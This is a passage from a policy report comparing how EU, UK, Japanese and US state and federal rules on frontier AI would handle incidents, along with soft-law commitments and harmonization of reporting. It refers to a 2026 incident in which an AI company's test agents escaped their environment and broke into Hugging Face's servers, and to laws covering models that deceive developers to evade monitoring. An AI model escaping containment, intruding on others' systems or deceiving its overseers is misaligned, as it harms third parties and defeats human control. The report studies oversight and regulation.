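For the other incidents, ministers could only ask OpenAI for its logs, access to the internal-only model, or a pause in similar tests, and OpenAI could have refused without breaking any British law on AI. Ordinary criminal law would not have helped much. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to break into a computer, but only if a person intends to get unauthorized access, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend to.

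In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A month earlier, Narayan had defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Unlike the others, Britain had first-hand evidence of how such agents behave, because its own staff had run one of the tests that went wrong, so it didn't have to rely entirely on a company's account.

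### Japan's Article 16 and the planned amendment

Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act covers improper research and development as well as improper use, so Japanese officials would not have faced the EU's argument about models in testing.

Japanese officials would have had trouble using the rest of the article, which concerns violations of the rights of people in Japan, because the best-known victim, Hugging Face, is an American company. If the attack had exposed Japanese users' data, officials could have asked OpenAI for an explanation and recommended better containment, but OpenAI could have ignored them without penalty.

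The incidents probably influenced the government's planned amendment, though the evidence is indirect. The planned duty to stop AI from breaking into other companies' servers, which Kyodo reported in November, closely matches what happened in July. But the working group had other reasons for acting, mainly that some companies wouldn't cooperate with Article 16 inquiries.

Even the amendment might not cover a repeat of the attack, because a research model that never leaves the laboratory isn't part of any AI service. The government could close this gap by applying the duties to everything a covered company does with its models, including tests.

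### Where each regime would have failed

None of the four regimes required an official to inspect a test environment before a company used it, so all four would have depended on the developer to contain its agents. They differ in what could have happened after containment failed.

| Regime | Point at which it would have failed to act |
|---|---|
| EU | When the Commission tried to penalize or restrict the internal-only model, if the research exemption covers it |
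| SB 1047 | After the 72-hour report, when the state had to prove a violation without technical staff of its own |
| UK | As soon as a company refused a request for logs, access or a pause |
| Japan, current law | At the start if nobody in Japan was harmed; otherwise when a company ignored the government's advice |
| Japan, planned amendment | At the start, if a model in testing doesn't count as part of an AI service |

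## What California enacted later and where the regimes converge

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, but SB 53 is much weaker and probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

### The expert report behind SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. According to CSIS, the group's final report in June 2025 emphasized transparency and suggested whistleblower protection and evaluations by outside experts. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial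 intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders describe their principle as "trust but verify".

An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and "much narrower than its predecessor". The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047, using the text of SB 53 from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation.

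| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt before training, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk | None |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; a transparency report is due by release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None; the developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
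| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Special protection for employees who handle risk; older state law covers other employees who report violations |
| Computing providers | Must check large customers | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

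The framework SB 53 requires must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents, among other things. California's Attorney General can seek fines against a developer that breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise, such as not releasing a model above a certain level of risk, becomes enforceable once the developer includes it.

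But SB 53 does not require the company to promise this, or to set the level anywhere in particular. SB 1047's protocol had to be good enough to satisfy a duty of reasonable care, whereas SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. A framework under SB 53 only has to cover the subjects the law lists, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

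### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and other training by the developer. Developers of these models, whatever their size, must report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework and risk assessment requirements apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

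With a revenue test in place of SB 1047's $100 million cost test, a model no longer drops out of the law when computing gets cheaper. But the change also creates a gap for well-funded developers with little revenue. Suppose a start-up has raised several billion dollars, spent $1 billion on training and earned $100 million last year. SB 1047 would have covered it fully, but SB 53 doesn't require it to have a safety framework. It also can't be fined for failing to report an incident, because SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

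SB 53 also imposes no duties for derivative models. The firm in the earlier example, which spent $12 million fine-tuning someone else's model, would have become a developer under SB 1047, but it has no developer duties under SB 53 because it did not itself use 10^26 operations.

Officials have less power to fix any of this under SB 53. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

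### Catastrophic risk and the gaps in reporting

A "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
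- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 improves on SB 1047 by listing loss of control as a separate item. Its cyberattack item is much narrower, however. SB 1047 covered a model that gave a human hacker precise instructions, while SB 53 covers only attacks that the model carries out more or less alone. SB 53's $1 billion threshold also applies to each incident separately, so three attacks on hospitals that cost $400 million each would not meet it, even though they cost $1.2 billion in total.

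The incidents that a developer must report are narrower still. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts, and this can include more than $1 billion in property damage with no injuries. Under this definition, a developer therefore doesn't have to report stolen weights until someone is hurt or the damage is enormous, when the warning is of little use. The only incident that is reportable without any harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

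The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did limited financial damage, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if it fell under the item on deception. It isn't clear that escaping through an unknown flaw, as the agents did, counts as deceiving OpenAI. SB 53 is more useful for the research model involved, because it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries or the incident reports, but the office will publish anonymized incident totals starting in 2027.

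California has nevertheless taken OpenAI to court. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, published on 15 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claim about misleading the public resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the claim about endangering it would be harder to bring under that law, which has no general duty to test models safely. Bonta would need to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its own framework, or use a different statute.

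The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of revenue for the company with a $20 billion turnover in the earlier comparison of penalties. Critics are just as worried that violations will go undetected. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

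### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses SB 53's compute and revenue tests but requires incident reports within 72 hours and more detailed frameworks. Its whistleblower protections and a ban on deploying high-risk models were removed before the bill reached her.

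Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also has a 72-hour deadline. From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit of large developers, a requirement that California gave up twice. METR points out that the auditor will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. This is close to the modest audit that SB 1047 would have required, but it avoids the awkward question of whether the company took reasonable care.

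Michigan and Massachusetts are considering similar bills. Utah's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state laws.

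Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main legal objection, that neither a president nor an agency can abolish a state law without a statute. No court has settled the matter. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026 before any judge ruled on the lawsuits against it, so the pressure can get a state to change its law even if the legal theory fails.

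The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a June draft with a three-year ban on certain state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The new bill has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

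In its original form, the bill would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces this with "floor preemption", under which state laws would remain in force only if they protect people better than the federal law. Someone would then have to decide, for example, whether California's 15-day deadline and whistleblower rules together protect people better than the federal package.

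The bill's prospects are uncertain. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached a floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. SB 53 remains enforceable until Congress acts or a court rules.

### The Seoul commitments

The international agreements on frontier AI are all soft law. The closest to SB 1047 is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu AI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

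Each company promised to assess its models' risks throughout the models' life and to define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. It also promised to publish a framework explaining this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Finally, it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the model's risk below the threshold. That last pledge goes further than anything SB 53 requires, and it resembles the release ban that Newsom vetoed.

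About a dozen of the signatories had published frameworks by the spring of 2025, so most kept the promise that is easiest to check. There is less evidence that they kept the others. A tracker cited by CSIS gave Anthropic a B minus on the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 34%. These outside grades are based largely on what companies publish, so a developer that does good work without publishing it will score badly.

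Companies have rarely had to act on the pledge to hold back a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments but notes that no authority could have required the restriction. A competitor with the same model could have sold it to anyone and faced only criticism.

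### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. More than 50 countries now support the process through a "friends group". The code's 11 recommended actions include finding and reducing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what models can and can't do, sharing information about incidents, investing in security and helping people recognize AI-generated content. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code doesn't include setting a threshold at which a company must stop.

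In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu and NTT.

Companies are easier to compare because they all answer the same questionnaire. But nobody audits the answers, and companies face no penalty for vague ones. The published reports are therefore evidence of what companies are willing to put in writing, but only weak evidence of what they do.

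### The network of safety institutes

Governments with AI safety institutes set up an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name much as the UK and the US had done with their own institutes.

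The network asks its members to share methods and run tests together. In one joint exercise, testers in several countries gave models the same kinds of harmful requests in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, a pattern that an American or British institute working alone could easily have missed.

Membership in the network doesn't oblige a government to share a model or accept another institute's results. It also gives members little protection. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers, even though both countries belonged to the network.

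### Which mechanisms the regimes share

The table marks each mechanism as binding, voluntary, proposed or absent as of December 2026. The Seoul commitments apply wherever a signatory operates, so the table counts them where a government has no rule of its own. "Yes" for SB 1047 means the bill would have made the mechanism binding.

| Mechanism | SB 1047 | California now | EU | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
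| Written safety framework | Yes | Binding | Voluntary (Code) | Voluntary (Seoul) | Voluntary (Seoul) |
| Published framework or summary | Yes | Binding | Voluntary (Code) | Voluntary (Seoul) | Voluntary (Seoul) |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Binding, by the developer's own method | Binding | Voluntary (Seoul) | Voluntary; safety duty proposed |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | Yes | Binding only if the framework promises it | Voluntary (Code) | Voluntary (Seoul) | Voluntary (Seoul) |
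| Shutdown capability | Yes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proposed, as guidance for AI agents |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Yes | Absent | Voluntary (Code) | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Yes | Binding | Binding | Absent | Proposed |
| Whistleblower protection for AI risks | Yes | Binding | Binding for jobs under EU law | Binding, under general law | Absent |
| Testing by government | No | Voluntary, at federal level | Binding | Voluntary; inspection proposed | Voluntary |
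| Official power to stop a model | Yes, through a court | Absent | Binding | Absent | Proposed orders, scope unclear |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Fines for neglecting frontier safety duties | Yes | Binding | Binding | Absent | Proposed |

The regimes agree most in the first three rows, and CSIS found something similar when it compared nine frameworks: six state bills (including SB 1047), the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called for a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all called for security measures.

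CSIS found much less agreement on what to govern. The frameworks differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how severe a catastrophe must be. American bills set high thresholds for deaths and damage, while the EU also covers manipulation and risks to fundamental rights and the environment. The risk assessments required by two laws can therefore be quite different.

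The nine frameworks are not independent evidence of agreement. Wiener wrote two of them, New York and Massachusetts later adopted SB 53's tests, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence the same legislators. The comparison includes no British or Japanese law. The overlap is therefore good evidence that American states and the EU agree on a few basic measures, but weaker evidence of a global consensus.

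### Why the rules look alike

Among American states, copying largely explains the convergence. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order and also appears in SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act. The states also share SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties, $1 billion of damage and $500 million of revenue. Legislators working separately would not have arrived at the same numbers.

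Copying explains the similarities between California's and the EU's rules less well, because the thresholds, harms and penalties all differ. CSIS rejects the idea that the EU simply exported its rules and prefers "coevolution", in which the same people worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the drafting on risk mitigation for the EU's Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both California's expert report and the Code's transparency chapter. Many of the same companies and advocacy groups lobbied in both California and the EU.

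日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's outline of 18 November 2026 cites the duties in California's and the EU's laws as part of the case for binding rules. But the outline adopts neither law's compute threshold, adds a test of domestic use that neither law has, and would punish companies only for ignoring the government. The foreign laws seem to have made it easier for Japanese officials to propose binding rules, without determining what the rules would be.

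A second explanation is that legislators wrote down what companies were already doing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, both before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. SB 53's findings describe such frameworks as an established industry practice and justify the law on the grounds that some developers' reporting is inconsistent or inadequate. CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' frameworks already matched much of the EU's Code.

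However, governments also influenced these practices, since several companies published a framework only after governments had asked them to in Seoul. The laws also omit some of what companies promised. Twenty companies had pledged not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control, but New York's legislators removed a ban on deploying such models. The laws include the duties that companies will accept as enforceable, which are fewer than those they will promise voluntarily.

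The third explanation, that governments were responding to incidents, can't account for the basic measures, because the AI Act, the Code, SB 53 and RAISE all predate both Mythos and the agent attacks of 2026. Incidents explain the recent changes better. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Congresswoman Houchin, a supporter, pointed out in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. But Trahan and Obernolte had released the draft behind the bill in June, so the incident gave them a better argument for rules they already wanted.

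Japan's outline mentions both the refusals to cooperate with Article 16 inquiries and growing concern since 2026 about cyberattacks, weapons and AI that behaves unexpectedly.

Company practice best explains why so many regimes have safety frameworks, and copying best explains why American laws share the same numbers. Incidents mostly affect when governments act and whether they add penalties. If this is right, the agreement in the table is weaker evidence that the rules work than it seems, because governments that start from the same companies' documents can all arrive at the same rule without any of them checking that it works.

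### The case for one report

A frontier developer may soon have to report the same event to many authorities. Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that an AI agent it had lost control of has caused a person's death. The agent is no longer running, so there is no imminent danger. The second column covers a case in which someone has instead stolen the model's weights and nobody has been hurt.

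| Authority | Report on the death | Report on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 March | Probably none |
| Illinois | 4 March | Probably none |
| EU AI Office, under the Code | 11 March | 6 March |
| California | 16 March | None |

The company would have to file four reports on one death while its engineers were still working out what happened. It would also have to repeat evaluations, which is more wasteful than repeating reports because few people can do evaluations well.

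Anthropic made this argument to Japan's working group on 11 November. It asked for a system where one model evaluation and one report would be valid in several countries, and proposed that a company's report to the Hiroshima Process should count towards its legal duties in Japan. Google asked Japan to align any incident reports with its existing system for cyber incidents. The outline a week later adopted the general idea, calling for harmony with foreign rules to ease the burden on global companies, and for no duplication of procedures under other laws.

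SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with that rule instead of reporting separately to the state. Breaking the federal rule counts as a violation of SB 53, so California keeps its power to enforce. The clause covers only federal rules, but Japan could write a similar one for reports to the EU's AI Office.

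### The case against uniform rules

A shared report is much easier to defend than shared rules. The theft in the example would be reported in the EU but probably not in the three states. If all four authorities had to agree on one definition of an incident, the simplest compromise would be the narrowest definition, and the AI Office would lose a warning it now gets. CSIS calls the measures that everyone accepts the "minimum common denominator" for its frameworks.

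Uniform rules would also end useful experiments. Illinois was free to go beyond California, so it will be the first of these states to find out whether yearly audits work. CSIS thinks SB 53 has already had a "lock-in effect" on other states, which moved towards it after it passed. A federal law that fixed SB 53's terms nationwide would make its gap on stolen weights much harder to close.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by roughly $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It covers all state AI laws, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025 alone by CCIA's count. That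 makes it weak evidence about the cost of frontier safety laws, which only three states have and which apply to a handful of very rich companies.

Companies also mean different things by harmonization. Anthropic wants fairly demanding common rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company has proposed letting governments block dangerous models, with fines linked to global revenue. Google asked Japan for much lighter rules, with no duties before release. A government that agreed to "harmonize" would still have to choose between these approaches.

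Some differences between the regimes are justified. Safeguards can be weaker in Japanese than in English, so Japan would be unwise to accept an English-language evaluation as proof that a model is safe for Japanese users. It could still accept results that don't depend on language, such as a test of whether a model can break into a network, and ask for the other tests to be run in Japanese.

A sensible arrangement would be a common form that every authority accepts, with each government keeping its own deadlines, triggers and right to request more information. The company would write one account of the theft and send it wherever the law required. This would still need some trust between governments, because a full report on a model's weaknesses could also help an attacker, and the US has already tried once to decide when an ally could see American models.
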